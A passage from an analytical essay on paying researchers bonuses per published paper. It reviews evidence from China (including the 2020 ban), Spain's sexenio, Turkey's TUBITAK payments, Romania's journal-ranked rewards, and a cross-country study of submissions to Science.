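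By 2016 the bonus for a *Nature* paper was about 44 times that for a *PLOS ONE* paper, whereas Norway never weighted one article more than three times as heavily as another. But the smaller payments for ordinary journals probably mattered more to most researchers, who were unlikely to publish in *Nature*. An author with a 1% chance of acceptance there had an expected bonus of about US$438, less than half the payment for a *PLOS ONE* paper.

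Those payments were still large compared with salaries. Quan and colleagues put a professor's average salary at about US$8,600 a year and a new professor's basic salary at about US$3,100. The largest bonus was therefore worth about 19 years of average pay, and the average bonus for the information science journal was worth about four-fifths of a new professor's basic salary. These ratios understate the bonuses in one respect, because the salaries are adjusted upward for China's lower prices while the bonuses are converted at the market exchange rate. However, the salary figures come from a book published in 2012, and pay had probably risen by 2016, which would make the ratios too high.

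Many researchers were offered much less. In a survey reported in *China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment* (2018), 550 of 731 respondents said their department or university rewarded papers in foreign English-language journals. Typical bonuses ranged from 500 to 5,000 yuan (about US$75 to US$750). Policies differed even within Beijing Normal University, where a geographer reported 5,000 yuan per indexed paper, an information scientist reported 1,000, and an environmental scientist said their department paid only for high-quality articles.

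### The author of 279 papers

Quan and colleagues also describe the best-known case of a researcher responding to bonuses. Between 2004 and 2009, a Heilongjiang University professor surnamed Gao published 279 papers, about one a week, in a single journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*. Gao's laboratory looked for new crystal structures and reported each one there. Gao received more than half of all the bonus money the university paid in that period.

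In the original account, Lei and Lai present the case as a choice of quick bonuses over long-term research. That would be diversion, since the professor could have spent the time on more ambitious projects, but nobody knows what Gao would have done on a fixed salary. The papers may also have been sound, since a newly determined crystal structure is a small but real addition to knowledge. The case shows how profitable it could be to repeat one kind of short study. It is weak evidence about researchers in general, because an author who takes more than half of a university's bonuses is unusual.

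### Did the bonuses increase output?

Quan and colleagues describe the bonuses but did not test whether the payments affected the number of papers, as they acknowledge in their conclusion. Elsewhere in the article, however, they call the policy successful and credit it with a radical increase in China's international publications.

The national figures they report do not show this. Between 1995 and 2013, the number of Chinese papers in the Web of Science rose about 18-fold, from 13,134 to 232,070, while spending on research and development rose about 34-fold, from US$5.23 billion to US$177.70 billion. Papers per dollar therefore fell by about half, before allowing for inflation. Much of the money paid for industrial development rather than academic research, so the two increases need not have matched. Still, with research spending growing this fast, output would have risen a great deal without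 any bonuses.

Some of the growth also came from researchers switching from Chinese to international journals. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, report that the number of papers in China's main domestic database began to fall in 2010. In 2019, Chinese researchers published more papers internationally than domestically for the first time. Bonuses that excluded most Chinese journals gave authors a good reason to switch, but so did promotion rules and doctoral requirements.

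In *Piece rates for professors*, Heywood, Wei and Ye (2011) examined a major Chinese university that had sharply raised its payment per article. Using difference-in-differences, they found that research productivity rose by 50%. This is much better evidence than Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan's comparison of countries by their submissions to the journal *Science*, because national differences are less likely to explain a change within one university.

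The increase at this university came entirely from people who were already active in research. Such researchers have more good work to lose, so diversion is a greater concern here than in Norway, where output grew fastest at institutions with less of a research tradition. The rise in productivity does not show whether any good work was lost.

The result may not apply to other universities, because it concerns a large increase in an existing bonus. A university that introduces a small bonus might see little change. Some of the additional articles might also have appeared anyway, in journals that didn't qualify for a bonus. A stronger test would compare universities that introduced or raised bonuses in different years, and the dated policies that Quan and colleagues collected could supply some of the data. Several earlier Chinese case studies also found that bonuses increased motivation and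 output, but each covered only a particular institution or group.

### The orders of February 2020

The government had criticised paper counts for years before the 2020 ban. In 2018 five national bodies, including the education and science ministries, asked universities not to rely excessively on papers, titles, degrees and awards, but Shu and colleagues saw no significant change as a result.

The pandemic made the issue urgent. In January 2020, Chinese scientists reported evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, and local health workers learned of it from the article. Many people in China accused the researchers of putting publication ahead of controlling the disease. The two ministries issued new orders in February.

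The education and science ministries' joint order, *Opinions on Regulating the Use of SCI Paper Indicators in Universities* (2020), states that the number of papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), their citations and their journals' impact factors are not a direct basis for judging academic quality. Under the order, reviewers of basic research should consider a paper's originality and scientific value instead of its journal. Reviewers should judge applied research mainly by whether it solves practical problems, and defence research generally without reference to papers.

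According to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020), the order told institutions to stop paying bonuses for journal papers and not to hire or promote people solely on the number of their papers or citations. Institutions that continued to reward SCI papers would lose funding for special projects. The order used milder wording for publication targets, calling it "inappropriate" for universities to set them for departments and individuals, according to the translation in Xinhua's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system* (2020).

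The ministries wanted to replace the counts with expert judgement of a few works. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *The End of Publish or Perish?* (2020), researchers seeking national grants or awards could submit no more than five representative papers a year, and a third of these had to be in Chinese journals. The national science foundation began asking applicants for five representative papers without citation figures. In July the government also banned using national grants to encourage paper production.

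A further rule let researchers use research money to pay the fees that open-access journals charge authors only if the journal was of high quality. Shu and colleagues calculated that between 66% and 94% of China's 89,165 open-access papers from 2018 would have been ineligible, depending on which ranking defined high quality. Many observers expected output to fall. Futao Huang of Hiroshima University told *Nature* that the policy might reduce both the number of fraudulent or low-quality papers and China's total in indexed journals.

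### How far universities complied

The order was strictest for elite universities, although ordinary universities had paid the most per paper in 2016. The ministries' covering notice (2020) required universities in the Double First-Class programme, the successor to Projects 985 and 211, to revise their rules and report by 31 July 2020. Other universities were to follow the order in light of their own circumstances.

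Provincial governments added little to the ministries' orders. According to Shu and colleagues, 16 of the 31 provincial science departments issued their own documents in the following year, and the rest only forwarded the ministries' texts. None of the 16 proposed an alternative to SCI counts. The ministries favoured peer review, but Chinese academics had long worried that personal connections would influence it, and many had considered the counts fairer.

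The ban also covered only direct cash awards for individual papers. Shu and colleagues report that some universities replaced these awards with points for each SCI paper, which staff could convert into salary at the end of the year. An author paid this way has much the same incentive as before. But for this practice they cite only the 2017 article by Quan and colleagues, which predates the ban, so it is unclear how many universities switched in response. *A study on the content of integrity policies and research integrity management in Chinese universities* (2023) found that universities interpreted the reform differently and that some suspended performance awards for the year.

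Large bonuses reappeared openly. In 2024 two universities of traditional medicine, in Nanjing and Guizhou, each awarded 1 million yuan (US$138,000) to a team that had published in *Nature* (Zou, 2024, *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate*). Supporters could point out that the ministries had also encouraged high-quality papers in international journals. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Educational Sciences said the universities made the awards because such a paper brings reputation, students and government money.

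Smaller bonuses also continued. In January 2024, almost four years after the ban, a public vocational college in Nanchong, Sichuan, issued new rules for rewarding research. Zhong (2026) recounts in *University Refuses to Pay Research Reward Because Employee Has Left* that a lecturer claimed 35,000 yuan under these rules for a paper published in *Scientific Reports* that July. The college refused to pay because the lecturer had resigned before it assessed the claims. Neither side argued that the ban made the reward improper.

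Other institutions have moved away from such payments. Shanghai Institute of Technology has abolished its general rewards for papers and patents and now concentrates on landmark original work, according to *A Shanghai University Makes Clear: No "Up or Out"* (Yuan, 2026). But the wider reform is incomplete. In September 2026 the science minister was still describing pilot reforms of how 123 universities and institutes evaluate researchers, according to *Science Ministry Pilots Talent Evaluation Reform at 123 Universities and Institutes* (Liu and Cao, 2026).

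There is also no settled replacement for the counts. Zhu and Ye (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that experts judge the content of research and its practical use, with citation data as supporting evidence. They acknowledge that this takes much more time and labour than counting, and that the usefulness of research may not be apparent for years.

### Output and citation impact since 2018

China's output did not fall after the orders. Its researchers published 590,649 papers indexed in the Web of Science in 2020, a record at the time. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) provides longer series from Scopus. It is mainly about international collaboration, so it separates papers with foreign co-authors from those written entirely within China.

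| | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 | +117% |
| Papers by authors in China only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 | +133% |
| Papers with foreign co-authors | 140,000 | 230,000 | +64% |
| Relative citation impact of papers by authors in China only | 0.85 | about 1.01 | +19% |

Wagner says total output grew by 54%, but the paper's own figures show growth of 117%. The additional 706,000 papers are 54% of the 2025 total, which is presumably where the number comes from.

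The average impact of domestic papers also rose, from 15% below the world average for their field and year to about level with it. Papers with foreign co-authors had a much higher impact, between 1.72 and 1.86 times the world average from 2018 to 2022. But their share of the total shrank from about 23% to 18%, which limited the rise in the overall average. If the impact of papers with foreign co-authors stayed in the same range until 2025, the average for all Chinese papers rose from roughly 1.07 to 1.15 times the world average. Total impact would then have more than doubled, because the number of papers also grew.

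These impact figures are less certain than the paper counts. Wagner advises caution about values after 2022 because citations lag publication. The home-country bias in citations that Traag describes could also have raised the average as output doubled. Even so, the data show no fall in average impact as volume grew.

They also cannot show that the ban improved quality. Wagner's series begins only two years before the orders, and China was training more scientists and equipping better laboratories throughout. That growth would probably have raised impact gradually with or without bonuses.

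### Why continued growth is a weak test of the ban

Publication counts from 2020, the first year of the ban, are weak evidence of its effect. Even the elite universities had until the end of July to revise their rules, and many papers published that year must have been written, and some accepted, while the bonuses were still in force. *Analysis of Eastern Asia's Contributions to Major Orthopaedic Journals* found that Asian countries' papers in six journals kept increasing in 2020, and inferred from this that researchers go on publishing without cash incentives.

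Data up to 2025 allow enough time for the ban to affect publications, but it is still unclear how fast output would have grown without it. China's papers in SCI journals increased from about 120,000 in 2009 to 450,000 in 2019, or 14% a year. Its Scopus papers grew by about 12% a year between 2018 and 2025. The slower growth could be due to the ban, the difference between databases, or the difficulty of growing as fast from a larger base.

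Growth in the national figures could hide a small drop in output after bonuses ended, but a large drop would be hard to miss. Suppose bonuses had raised output by 50% everywhere and every university stopped paying. Output would eventually fall a third below its previous trend and, at 12% growth a year, would take about three and a half years to recover. If bonuses had raised output by only 10%, and universities producing half of all papers stopped paying, the loss would be less than 5%, which the same growth would make up in about five months.

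Continued growth is therefore good evidence that Chinese output did not depend heavily on direct cash payments, that the ban did not end those payments, or both. It does not show which, but it is certainly doubtful that the ban ended the payments, since many universities continued to pay in some form.

Even full compliance would have removed only part of the reward for publishing. A recent doctoral graduate told Zou that papers were still widely used in 2024 to decide grants and promotion. Universities also needed papers because the Double First-Class programme still used publication and citation indicators to select members. Officials had little reason to change these criteria. Shu told Times Higher Education that senior education administrators had themselves won promotion partly on paper counts and international rankings (*China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*,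 2022).

In the economic model described earlier, the rate *α* is everything an author gains from one more paper. Before 2020 this included the bonus, a better chance of promotion and a stronger grant application. If a US$1,000 bonus disappears but the paper still helps its author win a promotion worth many times as much, the model predicts only a small change in effort. Output figures therefore can't show whether researchers who kept publishing cared about knowledge or about becoming professors.

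Li Tang of Fudan University gave Times Higher Education three other reasons, none dependent on bonuses, to expect continued growth: the SCI was adding journals, more Chinese researchers had studied or worked abroad, and international collaboration networks were expanding.

Evidence on misconduct is also hard to interpret. China accounted for 490 (24%) of the 2,061 retracted papers that Shu and colleagues counted for 2020. They found that its share of retractions had exceeded its share of publications since 2004, but they also put its share of the world's papers at almost a quarter, so any excess in 2020 would be small. Retraction counts depend on how hard people look for problems, and retractions often come years after publication. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies of subarachnoid hemorrhage* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 53.7% of doctors in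 training at 17 Chinese hospitals admitted to some form of research misconduct. The paper suggests pressure from the Double First-Class programme as a possible reason problems have persisted since the ban. But we can't tell from the survey whether misconduct rose or fell, because there are no comparable answers from before 2020.

Because universities complied unevenly with the ban, a better test would be to compare those that actually ended their payments with similar ones that kept them. Researchers could also track authors who lost a large bonus alongside authors who had never been offered one. Either way, they would need each university's pay rules from before and after 2020, including any points that staff could exchange for salary. Promotion rules would also have to stay the same long enough to separate the effect of cash from the effect of promotion prospects.

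## Spain, Turkey and Romania: personal payments tied to the journal

In China each university set its own bonuses, but Spain, Turkey and Romania have national schemes that pay individual researchers and take into account which journals they publish in. Paying only for papers in good journals, or paying more for them, should discourage the weak papers that get rewarded when every paper counts the same. The schemes therefore help to test whether payments can raise impact as well as volume, although Turkey's journal requirement was loose and the main Spanish studies measure only volume.

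### Spain's salary supplement

In 1989 the Spanish government began evaluating the past work of individual public-sector researchers. Applying was voluntary, and researchers who passed received a permanent salary supplement. Each evaluation covers six years of work, so Spaniards call the supplement a *sexenio*. In *Efectos negativos de los criterios de evaluación de la actividad investigadora*, Gómez-Hernández (2015) writes that the impact factors of the journals where applicants published came to dominate the criteria.

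Unlike a bonus for each paper, the supplement is a fixed sum for passing. One more good paper is therefore very valuable to a researcher who would otherwise narrowly fail, but brings no extra money to one who would pass anyway. The supplement is paid every year until retirement, so €1,000 a year, for example, would bring a researcher 25 years from retirement a total of €25,000.

Jimenez-Contreras, De-Moya-Anegón and Delgado-Lopez-Cozar (2003), in *The evolution of research activity in Spain*, traced 25 years of steady growth in the country's international publications. They divided the period into stages, the first running from 1974 to 1982, and identified the main causes of growth in each. Output rose above its earlier trend after the evaluations began. They attributed much of this increase to the new system, and Spanish policymakers also linked the two.

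Osuna, Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez (2010), in *Knocking down some Assumptions about the Effects of Evaluation Systems on Publications*, challenged this explanation by adding comparison groups. Researchers eligible for the supplement published considerably more after 1989, but so did the comparison groups. Spain was also spending more on research and employing more researchers, and its research system was maturing. Osuna and colleagues concluded that these changes explained the growth better than the supplement did.

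The supplement may still have had some effect, since growth in the comparison groups shows only that it did not cause the whole increase. But the national trend is not good evidence of that effect. This also weakens one of Butler's arguments about Australia, because she cited Spain as another country where payments raised output.

None of these results concerns impact, and the evidence on quality comes mainly from researchers' own accounts. Cañibano, Vilardell and colleagues (2018) studied departments that had built their reputation on originality, rigour and new methods. Researchers there felt pressure to publish more, and to publish in international indexed journals. They said they had less time to develop their work before publishing it, could not make full use of their sources, and found long-term projects harder to plan.

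This is how diversion would feel to researchers. But they may remember the past too fondly, and the pressure came from the whole evaluation system, including promotion, not just the supplement.

A condition based on international journals also affects which subjects and publishers benefit. Gómez-Hernández argues that it harmed Spanish scholarly publishers and excluded research in many areas of the social sciences and humanities. In a 2021 letter, Delgado-López-Cózar and colleagues called on the Spanish authorities to abandon evaluation policies that relied heavily on citation measures. Delgado-López-Cózar also co-wrote the 2003 study that credited the evaluations with raising output.

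### Turkey's payments to authors

Turkey's research council, TUBITAK, has paid authors for papers in Web of Science journals since 1993. It originally aimed to increase the number of Turkish papers in international journals. In 2013 it changed the aim to increasing their impact and visibility, and revised the payments to match. Until then it had sorted journals into groups A, B and C and paid the same amount for a paper in any journal in the same group. The council's president complained in TUBITAK's *Scientific Publications to be Incentivized Up to 5 thousand TL* that authors could receive the same sum for a journal with 80 points as for one with 100. From May 2013 the payment depended on each journal's score, up to 5,000 lira.

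The maximum payment had risen to 7,500 lira (about US$3,000) by 2015, according to an early version of Tonta and Akbulut's *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?*, and to 15,000 lira by 2020. Most payments were far smaller. Between 1997 and 2015 the council paid 124 million lira for about 156,000 publications, an average of roughly 795 lira (US$290 at the 2015 exchange rate) per publication, which co-authors had to share.

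Under the scheme, Turkey's output grew from about 1,500 indexed papers in 1993 to more than 28,000 in 2015, or about 14% a year. The country rose from 37th in the world by number of papers in 1993 to 18th in 2008. Judged by these figures alone, the scheme would probably be called a success.

### How an interrupted time series works

In *Does Monetary Support Increase the Number of Scientific Papers?*, Tonta (2018) tested whether the payments had caused the growth. He analyzed about 390,000 Turkish publications from 1976 to 2015, of which the council had paid for about 157,000. He used an interrupted time series, a method that predicts what would have happened without an event by extending the trend that preceded it.

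TIBCO's *Example 3*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, describes a simple case. In March 1974, Cincinnati's telephone company began charging 20 cents for each call to directory assistance, and the number of calls dropped sharply. Monthly records went back to January 1962, so analysts had 146 months of data from before the charge. They could use these to estimate how many calls to expect without the charge, and how much the actual number usually differed from that estimate.

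A country that publishes unusually many papers one year will probably do so the next year too, and the prediction has to allow for this. Tonta used a standard model for such data, ARIMA(1,1,0). The numbers mean that the model uses one previous value, works with year-to-year changes rather than levels, and makes no separate use of past forecasting errors.

Let *y*ₜ be the number of papers in year *t*, and *d*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ the increase since the year before. In a version that allows for steady growth, the predicted increase is

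*m* + *φ*(*d*ₜ₋₁ − *m*),

where *m* is the average yearly increase and *φ* is the fraction of last year's departure from the average that carries over into this year.

Suppose *m* is 100 papers and *φ* is 0.5. If output rose by 140 papers last year, the model predicts a rise of 120 this year. If a government starts paying for papers and output rises by 420 instead, the estimated effect is the extra 300 papers. The last step is to test whether that difference is too large to be ordinary variation.

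That example assumes an immediate and lasting jump. TIBCO's *Time Series Analysis* also describes permanent effects that build gradually and sudden effects that wear off. Payments for papers are likely to work gradually, because research takes years. If they added 30 papers to each year's normal increase, annual output would be 300 papers above its old path after ten years, but no single year's increase would stand out.

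### No visible effect on Turkish output

Tonta looked for an effect in 1994, 1997 and 2003 (one, four and ten years after the payments began) and found it negligible each time. A separate comparison also suggested that the payments had little effect. Full articles made up 93% of the publications and received most of the support, but the number of other contributions, which received little support from the council, kept increasing too.

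Tonta warns that the method cannot separate the effect of the payments from the effects of other changes in the same years, such as growth in the number of research staff. But more staff would have raised output and made the payments look effective, which makes the result more convincing. The method would have missed a real benefit only if some other change had held output back at the same time.

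A gradual effect is harder to exclude. The Turkish data contain only 17 yearly observations from before the scheme, compared with 146 monthly ones in the Cincinnati example, so the earlier trend is much less certain. Other types of publication are also an imperfect comparison group because the same people write them, and payments that encouraged researchers to write more articles might also have led them to write more reviews and letters. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the payments produced a large part of the 19-fold growth, but it cannot show that they had no effect.

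The simplest explanation is the small size of the payments. Tonta calls them "micropayments" and suggests the council might do better to concentrate the money on a few high-impact projects. By contrast, productivity rose 50% after a sharp increase in the bonus at the Chinese university that Heywood and colleagues studied.

*Research funding in Turkiye* (2025) covers a longer period, from 1980 to 2023. It concludes that a 2005 reform of the council's funding triggered measurable increases in output and visibility, but that the momentum did not last beyond 2015. This is compatible with Tonta's result, because the newer study concerns the council's research funding in general, and a grant that pays for equipment and staff can increase output even if a small bonus does not.

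Growth in output slowed while the council was raising its maximum payment in lira, although inflation eroded much of the increase. A higher payment was evidently not enough to keep output growing as before. Other events could have contributed, particularly the government's dismissal of thousands of academics after the attempted coup of July 2016. The 2005 turning point is also weak evidence of the payments' effect, because a change in a national trend does not identify its cause.

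### Were the paid papers better?

Tonta and Akbulut's *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* examined impact rather than volume. Turkish authors published 225,923 indexed articles between 2006 and 2015, and the council paid for 100,919 of them. Tonta and Akbulut sampled 4,521 articles and counted the citations each had received by February 2018.

| | Paid | Unpaid |
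|---|---|---|
| Articles in the sample | 1,679 | 2,842 |
| Mean citations | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| Median citations | 7 | 4 |
| Articles with no citations | 9% | 16% |
| Articles in quartile 1 journals | 25% | 19% |
| Articles in quartile 4 journals | 28% | 33% |

They concluded that the two groups had received comparable numbers of citations. The paid articles averaged about three more citations, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 1% threshold they had chosen, which is stricter than the 5% many studies use. If the groups were really alike, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

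The result of this test also depends heavily on one article with 2,246 citations. It must have been unpaid, because citation counts vary too little among the paid articles for it to be one of them. Without it, the unpaid mean falls from 11.0 to about 10.2, and the variation within the unpaid group shrinks so much that, by a rough calculation, the difference between the groups becomes clearly significant even at the 1% level.

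Tonta and Akbulut also used a hurdle model, which is less sensitive to extreme values. It first estimates whether an article is cited at all, and then how many citations it receives if it is. Paid articles had 1.77 times the odds of being cited at least once. Among cited articles, the paid ones received 18.5% more citations, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 34%. The difference was about two citations per article, which Tonta and Akbulut considered too small to call the scheme effective.

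The model did not adjust for the year of publication, so some of this advantage probably comes from the paid articles being older. The share of Turkish articles that the council paid for fell from 59% in 2006 to 28% in 2015. If the decline was steady, the paid articles were on average about a year older than the unpaid ones, at a time when a typical article had been out for six or seven years. An extra year to collect citations could account for most of the 18.5% advantage.

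Errors in matching payments to articles would have had the opposite effect, making the paid and unpaid groups look more alike than they were. About 44% of all the articles received payments, but Tonta and Akbulut could identify only 37% of their sample as paid, because titles sometimes differed between the two sets of records. The unpaid group therefore probably included about 300 paid articles.

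But even a perfect comparison of these two groups could not show whether the scheme worked. Authors receive the money after publication, so only the prospect of payment could improve an article, and any author of an eligible article could apply. If that prospect led every Turkish researcher to write better articles, but half of them never claimed the money, the paid and unpaid articles would receive similar numbers of citations even though the scheme had improved both. The comparison would also fail to show any harm if the prospect had made all the articles worse.

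Judging the effect of the payments requires knowing how Turkish research would have developed without them, which unpaid articles from the same years cannot show. Tonta and Akbulut suggest following individual authors, but privacy rules had prevented them from linking payments to people.

The choice of journals is some evidence that the scheme did not transform Turkish research. About 21% of the sampled articles appeared in quartile 1 journals and 31% in quartile 4. Worldwide, more than 40% of articles appear in quartile 1 journals, which tend to be large, and about 15% in quartile 4. Without the payments, Turkish articles might have appeared in even lower-ranked journals.

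It was also a weak test of tying payment to journal quality, since more than a quarter of the paid articles were in quartile 4 journals. The council paid less for these articles, and from 2008 it let their authors apply only once a year, but it did not exclude them. In the social sciences and humanities it also paid for articles in journals with no impact factor, because it wanted more Turkish articles in those fields.

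### Responses to the details of the rules

Turkish researchers did respond to the payments in at least one respect. Yuret (2017), in *Do researchers pay attention to publication subsidies?*, used the council's rule on minimum payments. The council divided a journal's payment equally among a paper's authors, but paid nobody if each share was below 250 lira. For a journal worth 1,000 lira, four authors would get 250 lira each, but five would get nothing because each share would be only 200 lira.

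Yuret found evidence that authors kept the number of co-authors within this limit to qualify for the payments. This is more convincing than a national trend, because the limit varies by journal, and few other influences on co-authorship would vary in the same way.

This result is compatible with Tonta's. Leaving a name off an article takes no effort, but writing another article takes months, so a payment of a few hundred lira may change who is listed as an author without changing how much research gets done. Yuret's evidence does not show whether authors omitted contributors or worked in smaller teams.

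Demir (2018), in *Pros and cons of the new financial support policy for Turkish researchers*, found that a separate Turkish incentive, introduced in 2015, motivated researchers to spend more time on academic work. They published more articles in Turkish journals and in international journals outside the main citation indexes, but also in potentially fake journals. They presented more papers at questionable conferences, and some articles listed authors who had contributed nothing.

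An indexed journal could still be of poor quality. Tonta and Akbulut report that in 2015 more than 80% of TUBITAK's payments for anthropology went to articles in a single predatory journal. Turkish researchers had published 127 papers there, most of them unrelated to anthropology.

TUBITAK paid the same for journals of comparable standing in different fields, but Yuret (2016) found in *Interfield equality* that chemists at prestigious Turkish universities received 4.3 times as much as economists, because researchers in some fields publish far more papers than those in others. Norway had a similar problem between medicine and the humanities.

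### Romania's rewards for leading journals

Romania came to apply a much stricter condition, limiting most rewards to articles in journals ranked in the top half of their subject. When its Program for Rewarding Research Results began in 2007, it paid for anything in a Web of Science journal. From 2009 the amount depended on the journal's rank, and the top-half limit followed soon after. *The citation impact of articles from which authors gained monetary rewards* (Vîiu and Păunescu, 2021) describes the programme's rules and results.

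Between 2011 and 2015, the Romanian programme paid 4,000 lei for an article in a quartile 1 journal, 2,000 for one in a quartile 2 journal, and 20,000 for one in *Nature* or *Science*. In 2016 it increased the quartile 1 reward to 6,000 lei and the reward for *Nature* or *Science* to 40,000. In 2018, 6,000 lei was about US$1,520, more than two months of the average net salary. Researchers could spend the money as they liked and claim for any number of papers. By 2020 the programme had rewarded 38,425 publications.

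Officials checked that an article was in the database, confirmed the journal's rank and the authors' Romanian affiliation, and paid claims in the order they arrived, without judging the articles themselves. The rules did not mention retraction, and two of the rewarded articles have since been retracted.

The condition was also easier to meet than "the top half" suggests. About 40% of Web of Science journals belong to more than one subject category, and authors could use whichever category gave the better rank. From 2013, except in 2016, they could also choose between two measures of a journal's standing, the impact factor and the article influence score. The latter uses five years of citations and gives more weight to those from prominent journals. The number of rewarded papers rose from 1,500 in 2012 to 2,577 in 2013, when authors gained this choice.

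Higher-ranked journals also publish more papers. In the 25 largest science categories, quartile 1 journals publish about 38% of the articles and reviews, and quartile 2 journals about 28%. A scheme that pays for papers in the top half of journals therefore covers about two-thirds of all papers, so most of the papers it rewards must be ordinary.

### Why a journal's average is a poor guide to one article

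Paying by the journal means using its average citation count as a guide to each article, but a few articles receive most of a journal's citations. The table gives a hypothetical example of two journals with ten articles each.

| | Citations to each article | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A | 60, 15, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Journal B | 20, 9, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 3 |

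Journal A averages twice as many citations per article as journal B, almost entirely because one of A's articles has 60. Eight of A's ten articles are below its average. Among the 100 possible pairs of one article from each journal, the article from A has more citations in 49, fewer in 42, and the same number in 9. Knowing the journal is only slightly better than a coin toss for predicting which article has more citations.

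If A is in quartile 1 and B in quartile 2, the uncited article in A would have earned its author 4,000 lei under the Romanian rules of 2011 to 2015, and the article in B with 20 citations would have earned 2,000. Citations in real journals are skewed in the same way. Vîiu and Păunescu cite research showing that about three-quarters of the papers in *Nature* and *Science* receive fewer citations than the journals' impact factors would suggest. They call it an ecological fallacy to assume that each member of a group has the group's average quality.

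The fallacy matters less to a funder that pays for thousands of articles. If ten articles in journal A receive 100 citations and ten in journal B receive 50, paying twice as much for those in A gives the same average price per citation. The payments still match the impact of individual articles poorly, but that is mainly a problem of fairness to their authors. The funder gets the citations it pays for as long as the country's articles are cited as often, on average, as others in the same journals.

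### How the rewarded Romanian articles performed

Vîiu and Păunescu tested this with 10,281 articles that the programme rewarded between 2011 and 2015. They compared these with about 1.9 million articles from the same journals and years, and with world figures for each broad field and year. (The comparison within journals uses 9,812 of the rewarded articles, leaving out those in very small journals.)

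| Share of rewarded articles | Above the mean | Above the median | In the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the same journal and year | 35.5% | 50.0% | 10.6% |
| Compared with the world, same field and year | 36.2% | 63.0% | 13.1% |

Of the rewarded articles, 63% were cited more than the median, compared with about half of all articles worldwide. The rewarded articles were also somewhat more likely than others to be in the world's most-cited tenth. Vîiu and Păunescu emphasise that 63.8% fell below the world average for their field, but the median is a fairer reference level. Citations are so skewed that most articles of any kind are below average, including most of those in *Nature*.

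The Romanian articles were cited about as often as others in the same journals. Half were above their journal's median and about a tenth were in its most-cited tenth, as one would expect of articles picked at random. The programme therefore paid, on average, for typical articles from good journals, and did not achieve its stated purpose of identifying excellent research.

Results differed widely between fields. In clinical medicine, rewarded articles averaged 59 citations, compared with 37 for other articles in the same journals, although a few very highly cited articles can produce such a gap. In chemistry, the field with the most rewarded articles, rewarded articles averaged 18 citations, compared with 24 for the others. Only about a quarter of the rewarded chemistry articles were above the world average for their field, compared with more than half in engineering.

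The journal's rank did partly predict how often an article was cited. Articles in the higher reward class were much more likely than those in the lower class to be among the world's most-cited tenth, particularly in fields such as agricultural science, clinical medicine and computer science. Of the 18 articles in the *Nature* and *Science* class, 17 were in that top tenth. But in most fields, at least a fifth of the articles in the higher class were cited less than the world median, and these earned the same reward as the most-cited articles in the class.

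Vîiu and Păunescu's data are not enough to support their conclusion that such rewards do not seem to increase the impact of research. They did not compare the rewarded articles with Romanian articles from before 2007, or with the work of similar researchers who could not claim the rewards. Without the rewards, the researchers might have published the same articles in the same journals, or sent them to much weaker ones. The rule changes could help test whether money influenced where Romanians published. If it did, their articles should have moved in 2013 towards journals that qualified only under the new choice of measures, and away from them in 2016.

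### Foreign co-authors and the case for paying by the journal

Romania divides each reward among the Romanian authors only, so a Romanian with nine co-authors gets the whole sum if they are all foreign and a tenth of it if they are all Romanian. Vîiu and Păunescu found 387 rewarded papers that had at least ten authors but only one Romanian, including 32 from a large physics collaboration at CERN. Three were in the *Nature* and *Science* class and had more than 60 authors each.

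This is the reverse of the South African rule, under which a foreign co-author reduces the university's subsidy. It gives Romanians a reason to join international projects, which tend to produce highly cited papers, but also to avoid working with one another. The country's citation figures could improve because Romanians joined strong foreign teams, even if research in Romania stayed the same. Vîiu and Păunescu would divide the reward by the total number of authors and pay the Romanians only their share.

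They accept part of the case for paying by the journal, because a journal's rank is known at once and rewarding publication in good journals encourages authors to submit there. They recommend adding peer review and using journal measures that cover a longer period than the impact factor. They say the programme should, at the very least, describe its aim as more papers in leading international journals rather than greater impact.

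## Comparisons across many countries

A national payment scheme usually covers every university at once, so some researchers pool data from many countries to find a comparison group abroad. They have to give each reform a single date and group very different schemes together, and their results depend heavily on these choices.

### Submissions to the journal *Science*

In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) used the journal *Science*'s records of the research articles it received between 2000 and 2009, including those it rejected. Most studies cover only published papers, so they cannot show how many attempts failed. Authors from 144 countries submitted 110,870 articles, and the journal accepted 8,138 (7.3%). Franzoni and colleagues analysed 30 countries, which accounted for 95% of submissions and 99% of acceptances.

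Eleven of these countries introduced new incentives to publish during the decade. China, South Korea and Turkey paid authors a cash bonus for each paper. The bonus was about 7.5% of salary in Turkey and at least 5% in South Korea, and it could reach 50% or more in China. Germany and Spain linked publications to salary or promotion. The other six (Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand and Norway) linked them to university funding.

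The statistical model is a form of difference-in-differences that adjusts for spending on university research. The brackets in the table give 95% ranges, calculated from the published margins of error.

| Type of incentive | Change in submissions | Change in articles published | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | +46% (+35 to +59) | −2% (−46 to +78) | −32% (−53 to −3) |
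| University funding | +24% (+17 to +31) | +21% (−6 to +56) | −7% (−27 to +18) |
| Salary and promotion | +12% (+6 to +18) | +34% (+11 to +63) | +11% (−28 to +69) |

Submissions to *Science* rose most in the countries that introduced cash bonuses, but those countries published no more articles in the journal than before. Career rewards had the weakest association with submissions, but they were the only incentive clearly associated with publications.

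### Why submissions without acceptances matter

Authors decide whether to submit an article, but editors and reviewers, who get no share of the bonus, decide whether to accept it. If bonuses led researchers to do better work, acceptances should rise. If only submissions rise, authors are probably sending in articles they would once have thought too weak for the journal. Submitting takes little effort compared with doing the research, so a large bonus can make it worthwhile even when acceptance is unlikely.

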